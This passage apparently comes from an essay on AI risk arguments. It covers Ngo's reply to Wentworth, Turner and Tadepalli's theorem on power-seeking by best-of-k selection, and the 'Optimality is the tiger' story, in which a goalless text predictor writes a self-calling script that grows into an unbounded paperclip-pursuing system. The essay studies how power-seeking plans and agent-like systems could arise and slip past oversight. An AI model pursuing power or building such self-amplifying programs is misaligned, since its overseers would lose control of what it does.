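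Richard Ngo replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, yet chess programs search for winning moves without threatening anyone. Ngo guessed that the argument also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis. A supporter of Wentworth's view would therefore have to explain why a particular task is dangerous when others are not. Another commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard the task is and how closely it involves the real world. Ngo agreed that this makes sense but asked why the danger should begin at any particular level of difficulty.

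*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that best-of-k selection and quantilizers share perfect maximizers' tendency to seek power, even without a goal-directed model. In its Pac-Man example, either a ghost kills Pac-Man or he survives and reaches a cherry or an apple. If these three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order, a maximizer survives in four of the six possible orders. Best-of-2 with an equal chance of drawing each ending is also more likely to survive than die in those four.

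However, the result depends on all outcomes being equally likely to be drawn. Averaged over all six orders, best-of-2 ends in death one third of the time, the same as a single random draw. Survival is common mainly because two of the three endings involve it. A language model does not give all outcomes equal probability, so we cannot use the theorem to estimate how often selecting among its outputs would yield a power-seeking plan. Turner and Tadepalli consider the result less concerning for systems that people can redirect only towards different actions, not different final outcomes.

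*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a story about a text predictor with no goals or memory. A user asks for the best way to get many paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it writes a short script that calls the model for a list of ideas, calls it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. The user declines to run the script. In an imagined alternative where the user does run it, the script's programs keep calling the model, build on whatever works, and grow into a coordinated system that pursues paperclips without limit.

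The ceiling Np is little reassurance here, because the script is ordinary code that a capable model might write quite often. The danger arises after someone runs it, when each output shapes the next and the program keeps the results that work, as in chained selection. A critic commenting on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that agency is not independent of optimization power under any reasonable definition of the two. The story partly supports the critic, since it describes the finished system as close to an agent. But the text predictor inside it still has no goals, and an operator who only checked the predictor for goals would miss the danger.
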